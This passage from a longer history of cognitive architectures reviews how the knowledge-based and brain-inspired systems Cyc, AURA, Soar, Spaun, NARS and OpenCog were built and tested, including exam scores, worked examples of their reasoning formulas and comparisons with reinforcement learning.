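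Cycorp lost some marks for reasons unrelated to Cyc's knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, its program first tried to prove one of the options and, if that failed, tried to rule out the others. Sometimes this left several options, and the professors gave no credit for an answer with more than one letter. On the other teams, engineers chose between the two strategies for each question. Cycorp had a slight lead on the detailed-answer questions, where this problem did not arise. Its program also crashed the server through a memory fault, and Vulcan restarted it and let it run until time was up. Cyc composed its explanations automatically, some of them more than 16 pages long, while SRI and Ontoprise had people write short templates. The professors complained that trivial steps obscured the chemistry in Cyc's explanations.

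All three systems failed badly on five questions. One of them asked for the acidity (pH) of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's constant by its concentration and takes the square root:

```
[H+] = √(1.3 × 10^-10 × 1 × 10^-5) ≈ 3.6 × 10^-8
pH   = -log [H+] ≈ 7.4
```

A pH above 7 would make the acid a base. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water supplies, about 10⁻⁷ M, which here outnumber those from the phenol. To answer the question, a student has to notice that the result is absurd and work out which assumption in the method caused it. The systems could not do this because they could carry out the procedure but had no description of it to reason about.

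The organisers first suspected that all five questions required this kind of reflection, but on closer inspection they found different causes. One question asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The systems represented the two numbers differently but had no method for comparing two things and stating the difference. Another asked why chemists use approximations in equilibrium problems, and the systems lacked knowledge about chemists' methods. UT-Austin calls the systems' inability to reflect on their own reasoning one of their most intriguing shortcomings. This inability lost each system a few marks on this exam, as would be expected if each question needed only some parts of a mind. The systems would probably have lost more on an exam of novel problems.

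Many other failures were ordinary mistakes. SRI's engineers had written that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist knows is false. Ontoprise's system could calculate a solution's pH from the acid's constant but could not calculate the constant from the pH. Each error was easy to fix, but finding it took experts' time.

The pilot cost each team about $10,000 per page, or roughly $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. Angele and colleagues estimated that they spent two person-years and each rival spent four, although the tasks Barker and colleagues list for SRI's knowledge base total only 28 months. So starting from nothing took no more work than starting with a library or with Cyc.

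### AURA: scientists write the knowledge themselves

Vulcan responded to the cost by trying to do without knowledge engineers. From 2004 it paid for new tools, the best of which was AURA, developed by SRI, the University of Texas and Boeing. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how a scientist with 20 hours of training reads a textbook on screen and draws its content as a diagram of linked concepts, which AURA turns into logic. A biologist might draw a cell with its parts and mark having a nucleus as enough to make a cell eukaryotic (the type found in plants and animals). A student with four hours of training then types questions in simplified English. If the student describes a cell with a wall, a nucleus and a large vacuole, and asks whether it is eukaryotic, AURA finds the nucleus, applies the biologist's rule and answers yes.

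Scientists who had worked with the developers for months encoded 44 pages of biology, 67 of chemistry and 78 of physics. An outside company, BBN, then ran the test. The biology and physics knowledge bases answered more than 70 percent of the questions the scientists had been able to practise on, but only a little over 40 percent of all the new ones (47 percent in biology). The chemistry knowledge base answered 18 percent of the new questions. The chemist had tuned it too closely to the practice questions, and users could not enter step-by-step procedures in AURA.

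BBN also selected 50 new questions per subject that suited AURA's abilities. These scores say little about overall performance, but they allow a comparison of how much each additional hour of work was worth. In biology the results were:

| Who wrote the knowledge base | Hours of work | Correct on selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 120 | 21% |
| The same newcomer | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced biologist | 120 | 60% |
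| Experienced biologist | about 600 | 76% |

The newcomer's score rose steeply both because she became more skilled with the tool and because more biology was added. For the experienced biologist, five times as much work added only 16 points, and gains shrank in the same way in R1-Soar.

Labour per page also fell, from about 64 hours in SRI's pilot (28 person-months, assuming 160 working hours a month) to about 14 for the experienced biologist. Biology may be easier to encode than chemistry, and the newer figure leaves out the years of work on the software. Later, three biologists in India whom SRI had not trained directly encoded the same biology pages and scored 75 percent on all the new questions, compared with 47 percent for SRI's own expert.

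Adding knowledge reliably improved competence, but only in the subject to which people added it. One program could serve three sciences, which is more than an expert system could do, but someone still had to enter the knowledge for each chapter. People also still did much of the work of interpreting the questions. They dropped irrelevant details, split each multiple-choice question into several, and often rephrased a question repeatedly before AURA accepted it. Because they also knew the right answers, Gunning and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit.

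AURA's developers chose not to have the program read the textbook by itself because they did not expect any automatic method to be precise enough. Language models have since passed such exams without hand-written chemistry knowledge or translated questions. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 5 on the AP Chemistry exam and 5 on AP Biology.

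## Adding memory and learning to running systems, 2004–2019

The chemistry and biology exams tested knowledge that people had entered by hand. In 2005 DARPA began planning an exam for systems that would learn, as part of Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), a programme to design architectures based on what scientists knew about the brain. DARPA ended the programme before any system took the exam. In these years, researchers who added a memory or a learning process to an architecture mostly measured its effect on tasks they had chosen themselves.

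### The cognitive decathlon

BICA's first phase covered only design. Coughlin (2007), in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*, puts its budget at about $9.5 million, with another $50 million to $100 million planned for five years of building and testing. Randall O'Reilly, a University of Colorado psychologist who led one of the teams, already had separate working models of three brain regions. One recognised 100 everyday objects, another did memory tests, and the third did standard tests of mental control. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, he predicted major strides within five to ten years "just by gluing these existing models together". David Gunning, the DARPA manager in charge, expected models far closer to human cognition within five years, but only for specific applications and without a person's breadth.

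The planned exam would have tested O'Reilly's forecast fairly. Mueller's *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* describes a "cognitive decathlon" of roughly 20 tests in six groups: vision, search and navigation, hand control, memory, language, and simple movement. The standard was the ability of a two-year-old. A system with a simulated or robotic body would have to say whether two objects were the same when one had been rotated, copy a movement, learn what "on" means, and find an efficient route past several lights. (People's routes are typically only 5 percent longer than the shortest.) At first the system would only have to succeed at the tasks, but later it would also have to show the same broad patterns of success and error as people.

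Mueller and his colleagues wanted one flexible system that learned its skills, not a bundle of special programs. They meant the decathlon tests as steps towards more complex scenarios, so a partly finished system could have scored on some and failed others. Five years of such scores would have been good evidence on whether competence rises gradually.

DARPA decided not to pursue the second phase, and its spokeswoman cited only "changing priorities". *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007), a short news item, mentions speculation that the agency found the plan too ambitious, but no official confirmed this. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about whether the architectures would have worked. O'Reilly conceded to Coughlin that progress would have been hard to measure, and mentioned the idea of training a program on one video game and testing it on a new one. Mueller (2010),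 in *The Cognitive Decathlon*, reports that he later made many of the tests available in PEBL, a software package for psychology experiments.

### Three additions to Soar

John Laird's group at the University of Michigan, one of the BICA teams, was already extending Soar. Laird's *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2008) counts eight major versions between 1982 and 2007, all of which stored long-term knowledge only in production rules. The group added reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to reward, and separate long-term memories for facts (semantic memory) and the agent's own past (episodic memory).

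An agent consults either memory by putting a partial description, called a cue, into working memory, and the memory returns a match.

Semantic memory was tested less than episodic memory. In *Enhancing Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*, Nuxoll (2007) calls the first version of semantic memory, from 2006, an initial system and leaves open how an agent should extract general facts from its experiences.

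### Reinforcement learning: tuning the numbers

A Soar rule of the 1980s could state that one operator was better than another, but not by how much. Later versions let a rule attach a number to an operator. If the ordinary preferences do not settle a choice, Soar adds up the numbers for each operator and picks one at random, with odds that strongly favour higher totals. Nason and Laird, in *Soar-RL*, made Soar adjust these numbers itself, using a reward signal from the environment:

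```
correction = a × (reward + g × next total − current total)
```

The current total is for the operator Soar has just used, and the next total is for the one it chooses afterwards. The learning rate, a, sets how fast the numbers change, and g reduces the weight of future rewards. Soar divides the correction equally among the rules that contributed to the current total. Suppose an agent in a maze moves east. One rule gives this move −0.82 because of where the agent is and where it is going, and another gives it −5 because there is a monster to the east, for a total of −5.82. If the correction is −1, each number falls by 0.5, to −1.32 and −5.5. Because Soar adjusts each total using the next one, credit for a late reward gradually spreads back to the earlier moves that led to it.

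Nason and Laird tested this on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a boat must carry everyone across a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries on a bank. The agent received +1 for success and −1 for failure, and began with no information about which moves were better. After 500 attempts it usually succeeded. When they added one hand-written rule against undoing the previous move, the agent learned much faster, and its longest attempts fell from about 250 moves to about 45.

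Their other test was Eaters, a game like Pac-Man in which an agent scores 10 points for bonus food and 5 for normal food. After 20 training runs of 600 moves, an agent that looked one cell ahead had learned to prefer bonus food to normal food, and normal food to an empty cell. It scored exactly as well as an agent programmed with these preferences. An agent that also considered its second move did slightly better, but needed 56 more rules.

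Both trained agents easily beat one that moved at random, so the new component clearly worked, but it learned only a ranking that a person could have quickly written by hand. The programmer still had to supply the rules to be tuned, or templates for them, and therefore decide which features of a situation mattered. Nason and Laird wrote that how to construct such features automatically was not yet well understood. Chunking on the eight puzzle had depended on people in much the same way.

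### Episodic memory in a tank game

Nuxoll's episodic memory records the contents of working memory as the agent runs. When the agent supplies a cue, the memory returns the episode that matches it best, giving more weight to items that rules have used often and recently. The agent can then retrieve the next episode to see what happened afterwards. A later version stores each item once, with the periods during which it was present, so the space it needs depends on how much working memory changes rather than how much it holds.

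In Eaters, an agent that knew only how to move used its memory of past events to predict how each move would affect its score. At first none of its predictions were correct, but eventually nearly all of them were. In TankSoar, a game in which tanks hunt each other through a maze, another agent searched its memory for sightings of the battery that recharges a tank. It eventually found the battery in about a tenth of the moves that random search took.

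Combat was the hardest test. The opponent was a tank with 53 hand-written rules, which switched between attacking, chasing, retreating and wandering. Nuxoll copied this tank, deleted the rules that chose its actions during an attack, and had it decide as follows:

1. List the actions that are possible now.
2. For each one, build a cue from selected features of the situation and the action itself. Add a negative cue, which counts against episodes with a different action.
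3. Retrieve the closest episode and step forward through what followed, for at most ten episodes.
4. Score the action by how the points changed over that stretch, and choose the action with the highest score.

Games usually ended when one tank reached 50 points, and Nuxoll judged each version by its average margin of victory over a long series of games.

| How the tank chose its attacks | Result |
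|---|---|
| Memory, with equal credit for every action before an outcome | Lost |
| Memory, with more credit for actions close to the outcome | Won on average |
| The same, without the negative cue | Learned more slowly |
| The same, with a cue made of everything in the tank's current state | Lost, improving only slowly |
| Reinforcement learning, no episodic memory | Won by a clearly larger margin |

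The winning version learned tactics that nobody had written for it. It dodged missiles before they arrived, backed away while firing, and moved out of sight when it was at a disadvantage. It also beat a second opponent, by a wider margin. A learning algorithm had produced that opponent's rules for switching between attack and retreat.

These results do not cleanly isolate the effect of memory. Nuxoll compared a tank that used memory with one that used hand-written tactics. A tank with neither would have had no way to choose an attack. The memory-based tank also still relied on human knowledge, in the choice of features for the cue, and it lost without those hand-picked features. The reinforcement learner used almost the same features but scored better. Nuxoll attributed this to its learning from many repetitions, whereas one freak episode could mislead the memory-based tank for some time.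 He was not trying to show that episodic memory was the best way to learn the game.

In *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory*, Nuxoll and Laird proposed that episodic memory is a critical component of architectures for general intelligence. The best support for this is the range of uses they found for a single mechanism. Nuxoll used the same memory system in both games without adapting it to each task. He and Laird published a journal article on the work in 2012, and *A Multi-Domain Evaluation of Scaling in a General Episodic Memory* (Derbinsky, Li and Laird, 2012) applied Soar's episodic memory to games, mobile robots, planning and linguistics. But a programmer had to write a separate procedure for using the memory in each task. Nuxoll also left open how much an agent's experience of one task would help it with another, so his gains were not shown to carry over.

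### When the parts met

Nuxoll also combined episodic memory with chunking. In Eaters, this made decisions much faster because the agent could skip searches it had already made. In the tank game, the agent sometimes retrieved a misleading episode and turned its mistake into a rule, which Soar could not unlearn. Nuxoll tried to allow chunking only when the cue matched the episode strongly. But the new rules changed which items the agent used most, which changed the strength of later matches and made his threshold unreliable. The agent improved, but remained far worse than one that did no chunking and checked its memories with hand-written rules.

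Combining reinforcement learning with episodic memory went better. Gorski and Laird (2010) used reinforcement learning to teach an agent when to consult its episodic memory, a decision that Nuxoll had programmed by hand. When they replaced episodic memory with a much simpler memory that stored a single bit, the agent could not learn to use it effectively. This is rare evidence of synergy between modules, since what reinforcement learning achieved depended on the kind of memory it was paired with.

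### Rosie: learning a game by being told the rules

In 1987, Soar's most serious limitation was that a person had to write a new problem space for every task. Rosie, a Soar agent that controls a robot, partly removed this limitation. An instructor explains a task in restricted English, sometimes with a demonstration, and Rosie builds the problem space from the explanation. In *Interactive Task Learning for Simple Games*, Kirk and Laird (2014) taught Rosie the objects, players and rules of each game, and Rosie had to find good moves by itself.

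Kirk and Laird (2016) evaluated Rosie on seventeen games and puzzles, and Laird later put the total at over forty, including tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi. *A Demonstration of Interactive Task Learning* describes two versions of Rosie: a tabletop arm that also learned kitchen-like chores, and a mobile robot that learned to fetch things and deliver messages.

Rosie is the clearest case in Soar's history of one system learning to do a wider range of tasks without a programmer. It stores what it learns as a hierarchy of concepts, so an instructor who has explained what makes a space "clear" in one game would not have to explain it again for the next. Kirk and Laird found that this reuse reduced the instruction later tasks required. Chunking also cut the time Rosie took to process instructions, carry out newly learned tasks, and learn further ones.

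Rosie started with a built-in ability to parse simple sentences, a set of basic actions and concepts, general methods for searching for a move, and the knowledge of how to learn from a teacher. Everything it learned was a new combination of these. Learning forty games is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of them have a few pieces, a small board and rules that take a few sentences to state. Another game of that kind would add little to Rosie's breadth. The instructor also had to know the task thoroughly and explain it in language Rosie could parse.

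### Spaun: eight tasks, one simulated brain

Researchers at the University of Waterloo took the approach that BICA had hoped to fund, though with far simpler tasks. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) presents Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million neurons arranged in regions that correspond to parts of the human brain. Its only input is small images of characters, and its only output is drawing with a simulated arm. An "A" followed by a number from 0 to 7 indicates which task comes next.

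Spaun's eight tasks are copying a handwritten digit in the same style, recognising a digit, learning which of three options pays best, repeating a list, counting up from a number, answering questions about a list, completing a pattern from examples, and solving a simple version of an intelligence test. In the last task, Spaun might see 1 2 3, then 5 6 7, then 3 4, and have to supply the 5.

To repeat a list, Spaun compresses the image of each digit into a pattern of activity that stands for its visual features, then converts this into a pattern that stands for the number. It combines the number's pattern with another that stands for its place in the list, and adds the result to working memory. When a question mark appears, a model of the basal ganglia, where Anderson's group placed the firing of ACT-R's rules, redirects activity between the other regions. Spaun then reverses the steps to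 recover each digit, and draws it. Several other tasks reuse the same storage and recall circuits.

Spaun recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98 percent for people. Its adjusted score on the intelligence test was 88 percent, against 89 percent for people on comparable items, but only 5 of the 36 items in the original test are of this type. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

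Although a short program could do nearly any one of these tasks, Eliasmith and his colleagues presented Spaun as a single set of neural mechanisms that can do them all and switch between them without anyone modifying it. They acknowledged that Spaun could not learn completely new tasks, could not move its eyes or shift its attention, and dealt almost entirely with the digits 0 to 9. The team had calculated most of its connection strengths in advance, and connections changed strength only during the task with three options. They believed that more computing power would let them overcome many of these limits with the same methods.

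Spaun grew in stages. *Spaun*, by Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, describes an earlier version that had 2.3 million neurons and did six tasks, so the system was useful in a small way before it was complete. In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Xuan Choo rebuilt it as Spaun 2.0 and extended it to handle colour photographs and unexpected forces on its arm, and to follow general instructions. Its developers built each extension, as Cyc's developers built its specialised reasoners, whereas Rosie could learn a new game in a conversation.

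Spaun would be a good subject for ablation because its tasks share circuits. Removing its working memory would probably ruin list recall and question answering but might leave digit recognition almost intact. The 2012 paper reports no such experiment. In the press release *Waterloo researchers create world's largest functioning model of the brain*, Eliasmith mentions related work in which a loss of neurons like that in ageing lowered scores on cognitive tests, but that experiment thinned out neurons rather than removing a whole part.

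The Soar experiments support a narrower conclusion than Nuxoll and Laird's claim about general intelligence. Each new part helped on tasks that its builders had chosen because they called for it, such as remembering where a battery was. People had also written everything else the agent needed for each task, so the new part joined an otherwise complete system. Both graded competence and the threshold pattern would predict a gain under those conditions. Distinguishing between them would require testing versions of one system, with more and fewer of its parts, on a fixed and varied set of tasks like the decathlon.

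## NARS: one logic in place of many modules, 1995–2026

Laird's group added new memories and learning processes to Soar one at a time, and then had to find out whether they worked together. Pei Wang, who has worked on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, since the mid-1980s, thinks this is the wrong way to build a mind. According to Digital Futures' short biography *Pei Wang*, he received his doctorate from Indiana University in 1995 and has been at Temple University since 2001. If half-built minds are weak because their modules depend on others that nobody has built yet, a mind that runs on a single logic should show some ability early, and on many kinds of task.

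### The case against assembling modules

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* starts from the way textbooks divide the field, with separate chapters on search, reasoning, learning, planning and perception. Researchers treat each as a problem with its own definition and simplifying assumptions, and the resulting programs can be incompatible. For instance, a planner that assumes its facts are complete and certain does not fit with a learning program that produces only estimates. Wang calls such difficulties "mainly theoretical, not technical", so he does not expect better engineering to remove them.

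Evidence from Soar partly supports Wang's view, since chunking and episodic memory interfered with each other. But reinforcement learning and episodic memory worked well together, so separately designed parts don't always clash. OpenCog's design relies on the opposite idea to Wang's, that different processes will help each other if they share a memory.

Wang starts from his definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. His tutorial *NARS* (2016) breaks this down into three requirements: a system must manage with finite processing capacity, work in real time and be open to unexpected tasks. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine* (2006), he says that he aims for the fewest theoretical assumptions rather than the best performance, and that a system's intelligence depends on what it can learn to do, not on what it can already do.

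### Truth as a count of evidence

A basic statement in Narsese, the language of NARS, links two terms with an arrow that roughly means "is a kind of". "Dog → friendly animal" says that dogs are friendly. Each friendly dog the system knows of counts as positive evidence, and each unfriendly one as negative. Shared properties also support the statement, such as friendly animals and dogs both wagging their tails.

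Two numbers summarise the evidence. If w+ is the amount of positive evidence and w the total, then:

```
frequency  = w+ / w
confidence = w / (w + k)
```

The constant k is 1 in Wang's 2006 paper. Confidence can get close to 1 but never reach it, so NARS has no axioms, and new evidence can change any belief.

If NARS has one belief about dogs based on evidence from a village and another based on evidence from a city, it can merge the two by adding up their evidence, because the evidence comes from different sources.

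| Belief that dogs are friendly | Friendly dogs | All dogs | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| City | 9 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Merged | 12 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The merged frequency is closer to the city's because the city supplied more dogs. Confidence rises even though the two beliefs disagree, since it measures only the amount of evidence.

Deduction combines two statements that share a term, such as "dogs are friendly" and "Rex is a dog". Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, gives Wang's formula for the conclusion:

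```
frequency  = f1 × f2
confidence = f1 × f2 × c1 × c2
```

If the system believes that Rex is a dog with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, it concludes that Rex is friendly with frequency 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and confidence 0.5 × 1 × 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.43. A single direct piece of evidence about Rex would give a slightly higher confidence, 0.5. Confidence also falls quickly along a chain of inferences, reaching 0.35 after ten premises of frequency 1 and confidence 0.9.

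NARS also uses the same logic to learn general rules from examples. From "Rex is friendly" and "Rex is a dog", it derives by induction that dogs are friendly, with a confidence that is always below 0.5 because Rex is at most one piece of evidence. Merging then combines this evidence with what NARS has from other dogs. NARS therefore needs only inference and merging to learn a general rule, whereas Soar needs chunking and reinforcement learning. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) describes reasoning and learning as two facets of one process.

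OpenCog's logic, PLN, also attaches two numbers to each statement, but it uses estimates of how common each term is, such as the share of all things that are dogs. Wang leaves these estimates out of NARS because a system may have no basis for them. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024) compares the two logics on deduction and related forms of inference, and finds that the product of the two numbers is often similar when those estimates are very uncertain. The choice between the logics may therefore matter less than their builders' disagreement suggests.

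### Dividing limited time

NARS usually has far more tasks than it can work on. Wang's 2006 design groups everything the system knows about a term into a concept and gives each concept, task and belief a priority. At each step the system picks a concept, then a task and a belief within it. Items with higher priority are more likely to be picked, but the choice is partly random. NARS applies whatever inference rules fit the pair, stores the results and adjusts the priorities according to how useful the step was. When memory is full, it deletes the items with the lowest priority.

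Programmers don't write procedures for particular kinds of questions in NARS. The route to an answer depends on whatever else is in memory, so the same question may get different answers at different times. This design avoids the problem that expensive chunks caused in Soar, but it also means NARS may overlook or forget a belief it needs.

OpenNARS for Applications, or ONA, a later version that Hammer developed for practical use, adds a way to choose actions. It learns hypotheses of the form "if A has happened and I do this, B will follow", and scores each by its truth value:

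```
score = confidence × (frequency − 1/2) + 1/2
```

An action that worked on its only trial scores 0.75, and one that worked on 18 of 20 trials scores 0.88, so ONA favors the action with the longer record over one that may have succeeded by luck. If no action scores high enough, ONA works backwards, making the preconditions of its goal into subgoals. It also tries actions at random, less often as its hypotheses improve.

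### What each layer should add

Wang planned NARS in four stages. The first can absorb statements and answer questions. The second adds sets and relations, and the third adds statements about other statements, such as "Peter knows that birds are animals". The fourth adds events, actions and goals. A more recent scheme, which *DriftScript* (2026) summarises, divides the same logic into nine levels, ending with self-monitoring.

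Wang expects each stage to make the system more intelligent, although the first can handle only simple tasks. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* he also allows for lower degrees of intelligence in systems that implement the principles only partly, such as animals or early AI systems. If "more intelligent" means able to learn more kinds of task, he is predicting that competence will increase by degrees.

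*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), from a rival project, argues that introducing time only at the seventh level of the logic makes real-time control difficult. Hammer's ONA partly meets this objection by giving every event a time and counting evidence for "B follows A" less when the gap between them is longer.

### Demonstrations and controlled tests

The main versions of NARS in use have been OpenNARS, a Java program, and ONA. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang lists applications including a "smart city" project with Cisco to detect anomalies, a collision warning for drivers in a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and a test of the logic on medical diagnosis. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), Hugo Latapie of Cisco and his colleagues believed they were the first to use NARS for visual reasoning in real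 time. Hammer and others have since connected ONA to robots. In the Cisco and NASA projects, NARS worked alongside other techniques, such as deep neural networks, so these demonstrations are weak evidence of what the logic can do by itself. Wang's design allows for this, since it treats outside programs as tools the system can operate.

Controlled comparisons are more informative. Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method from 1989. Q-learning keeps a table with a number for each action in each state, and adjusts the numbers much as Soar does. Both programs received the same simple inputs. In Space Invaders, for example, the input showed only whether the enemy was to the left, to the right or straight ahead. Each program had ten runs of 10,000 steps per game.

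| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | Share of balls returned | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without it | Share of balls returned | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference is in the first version of Pong, where the bat keeps moving until the player stops it. What happens next therefore depends on an earlier action that the current state does not include. Q-learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict what follows, and it never learned to use the stop action. ONA, which looks for patterns in the last 20 events, learned to use it in seven of ten runs. Adding the bat's movement to the Q-learner's inputs would probably have helped it a good deal.

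In *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (2022), Beikmohammadi, a computer scientist at Stockholm University, ran ONA and Q-learning for 100,000 steps on seven harder tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection. The paper gives learning curves but no table of scores. Q-learning did better on CliffWalking (reach a goal without stepping off a cliff), Taxi (pick up a passenger and drive to the right stop) and the game Flappy Bird. ONA did better on the four FrozenLake tasks, where the player crosses a grid with holes in it. Only ONA solved the two slippery versions, in which a move goes in the intended direction a third of the time.

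Beikmohammadi ran each program only once per task, so luck may account for some of the differences. The Q-learner's settings also put it at a disadvantage on the ice task. Each new outcome replaced 70 percent of its old estimate, which works poorly when the same move can have three results, and a reward ten moves away counted for less than 1 percent of its value. He concedes that other settings might change the result, but argues that tuning them for each task would defeat the purpose of a test of generality. ONA received feedback only on success, while the Q-learner also received penalties, such as −100 for falling off the cliff. This may partly explain why Q-learning won on the cliff task.

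In the published version of *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) called NARS a promising alternative, particularly when outcomes are partly random. They thanked Hammer, ONA's developer, for advice and proofreading, so the comparison was not wholly independent of him.

Another experiment comes closer to testing adaptation in Wang's sense. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues had five programs learn to balance a pole on a moving cart, then swapped the left and right controls, and later swapped them back. Every program got much worse after the first swap. Only ONA did about as well at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that it had kept what it first learned.

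This is the best result for NARS, but the evidence is limited because ONA had five runs, compared with thirty for most of its rivals. People had also divided the cart's measurements into a few ranges for ONA, with the narrowest near the balance point, which gave it some knowledge of the task. Eberding and colleagues also report that two of the rivals met the target faster after each swap, which makes the conclusion less clear.

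### How early and how widely

If NARS learns from little data, as Hammer expects, it should reach a given score in far fewer steps than Q-learning. His own tests showed a modest advantage. ONA, a NARS implementation, learned Space Invaders at about the same speed as Q-learning, learned the simpler Pong faster, and had a slight early lead in the robot test.

On breadth, one program with the same default settings learned all of Hammer's tasks, and Beikmohammadi needed to change little more than the list of available actions. An expert system could not do that, but Q-learning could, and nobody regards its table of numbers as the beginnings of a general mind. The tasks were also tiny, with Space Invaders reduced to three situations and four actions. A DeepMind program had already learned 49 Atari games from the screen image by 2015, with one design and one set of settings.

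The games did not really test the advantage of a unified design either. Hammer switched off the part of ONA that reasons with general knowledge to keep the comparison with Q-learning simple, so his results come from the part that links events to actions. They show that a fraction of NARS can be useful, which fits graded competence. None of these experiments compared versions with more and fewer levels on the same tasks, so it is unknown what the rest of the logic would add.

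Wang would not accept such scores as a measure of intelligence in any case. He argues that a list of solved problems describes skills, and that a program can solve a problem by rigidly trying every possibility. The list also keeps changing, because once a program can do something, people stop thinking that it takes intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) considers comparing two systems more fundamental than giving each a number. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to his definition, accepts much of it but suggests that success at tasks could count slightly more, as it does when people judge animals and human experts.

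Wang's objection to fixed benchmarks is reasonable, but his own standard, what a system can learn to do, is also testable. Researchers could give one running copy of NARS a long series of unfamiliar tasks and see whether it learned the later ones faster. The game experiments did not test this, because they started afresh with each task. A defender of NARS could say that it has had too little experience to be broadly competent, since Wang expects it to learn nearly everything. If so, a unified design does not guarantee broad competence early on, and a system that needs a long education first would look, from outside, much like one that follows the threshold pattern.

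### Handing language to another program

In 2013 Wang published preliminary ideas for how NARS could learn language by the same reasoning it uses for everything else. He is still developing the theory. A second edition of his book on the logic came out in 2025, and his home page advertised a new book in Chinese on intelligence as adaptation in 2026.

Recent work uses a separate component to handle language. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a system that translates reasoning problems from English into Narsese and runs them in ONA, which determines the answer. Lenat and Marcus hoped for the same division of labour between language models and Cyc. To build a benchmark for the system, the researchers kept only problems that ONA answered correctly. This ensures that every problem has a translation that works, so scores can show how well a program translates English.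 They can't show how many problems ONA can solve, because the problems it got wrong were removed.

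## OpenCog and the claim that partial systems show little, 2001–2026

In the 2000s Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, worked on Ben Goertzel's team building the Novamente Cognition Engine, which later became OpenCog. Its design contradicts that of NARS. Wang expects separately designed modules to conflict, whereas Goertzel expects them to help each other when one gets stuck, an effect he calls cognitive synergy.

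Goertzel argued in 2011 that if general intelligence depends on such rescues, a half-built system should be weak, and that weak results along the way are no sign that a project has gone wrong. Lenat's "knee of the curve" had given Cyc a similar excuse for weak interim results, but Goertzel made it a general argument about minds.

### From Webmind to OpenCog

Goertzel, a mathematician by training, disliked the rule-based AI he read about in his youth because typing in everything a person knows seemed absurd to him. In the early 1990s he wrote programs meant to organise themselves by recognising patterns. They produced nothing practical, and he suspected they were too small. In the late 1990s he turned to the internet for scale, with a company and a system both named Webmind. The company closed in 2001. *OpenCog Hyperon* attributes Webmind's failure to produce a practical general system to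 the inadequate technology of the time.

Novamente reorganised the ideas behind Webmind, which had spread its thinking across a large population of small agents. Novamente instead kept its knowledge in one central store, and a handful of processes took turns working on it. This design suits ordinary computers better because they keep memory and processing apart. The team published papers on its algorithms and deployed the system in a few limited applications, mainly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 it released much of the code to the public as OpenCog.

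### One memory, several processes

The central store is the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links, both of which Goertzel's team calls Atoms. A link can join any number of nodes, rather than just two as in an ordinary network, and can also point to other links. The system can therefore store "Sophia is a robot" as one link and "Peter doubts that Sophia is a robot" as a second link pointing to the first. The AtomSpace also stores programs, so one part of the system can inspect and rewrite another.

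Processes find what they need by matching patterns. In MeTTa, the programming language of OpenCog's latest version, a small example looks like this:

```
(Ada owns a bicycle)
(Carl owns a car)
! (match &self ($who owns a bicycle) ($who can cycle to work))
```

The first two lines go into the AtomSpace. The last line searches the AtomSpace for anything matching the pattern "$who owns a bicycle", where $who can stand for any item, and returns "Ada can cycle to work".

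Several processes work on this store.

| Process | What it does |
|---|---|
| PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks) | Derives new statements from old ones and estimates how probable they are |
| MOSES | Breeds small programs, starting each population from one seed program and expanding it step by step |
| Pattern mining | Searches the AtomSpace for patterns by brute force, growing small ones into larger ones |
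| Clustering and blending | Create new concepts by grouping or merging existing ones |
| ECAN (Economic Attention Networks) | Gives each Atom a short-term and a long-term importance, which spread to related Atoms |

The Atoms with the highest short-term importance make up the system's working memory. The other processes give priority to important Atoms and raise the importance of any Atom that proves useful.

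### How one process rescues another

Each of these processes is a search, and the number of possible next steps can multiply until the search becomes impractical. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* defines a process as stuck when it finds no step that is likely, with good confidence, to bring the system much closer to its goals.

The paper's example is a system that has concluded that Bob is nice and has yet to conclude that Bob is helpful. With some invented details, a rescue could go as follows:

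1. PLN looks for a chain of statements from "nice" to "helpful". The AtomSpace contains thousands of statements about nice people, but none leads to helpfulness with a decent probability, so PLN is stuck.
2. The system translates what it knows about Bob and his acquaintances into a form that MOSES can use, with each person's traits as the inputs to a program.
3. MOSES breeds programs that try to pick out the helpful people. One of them does well by choosing people who are nice and who answer messages quickly.
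4. The system translates that program back into a logical rule with a probability attached. PLN applies the rule to Bob, who does answer quickly, and concludes that he is probably helpful.

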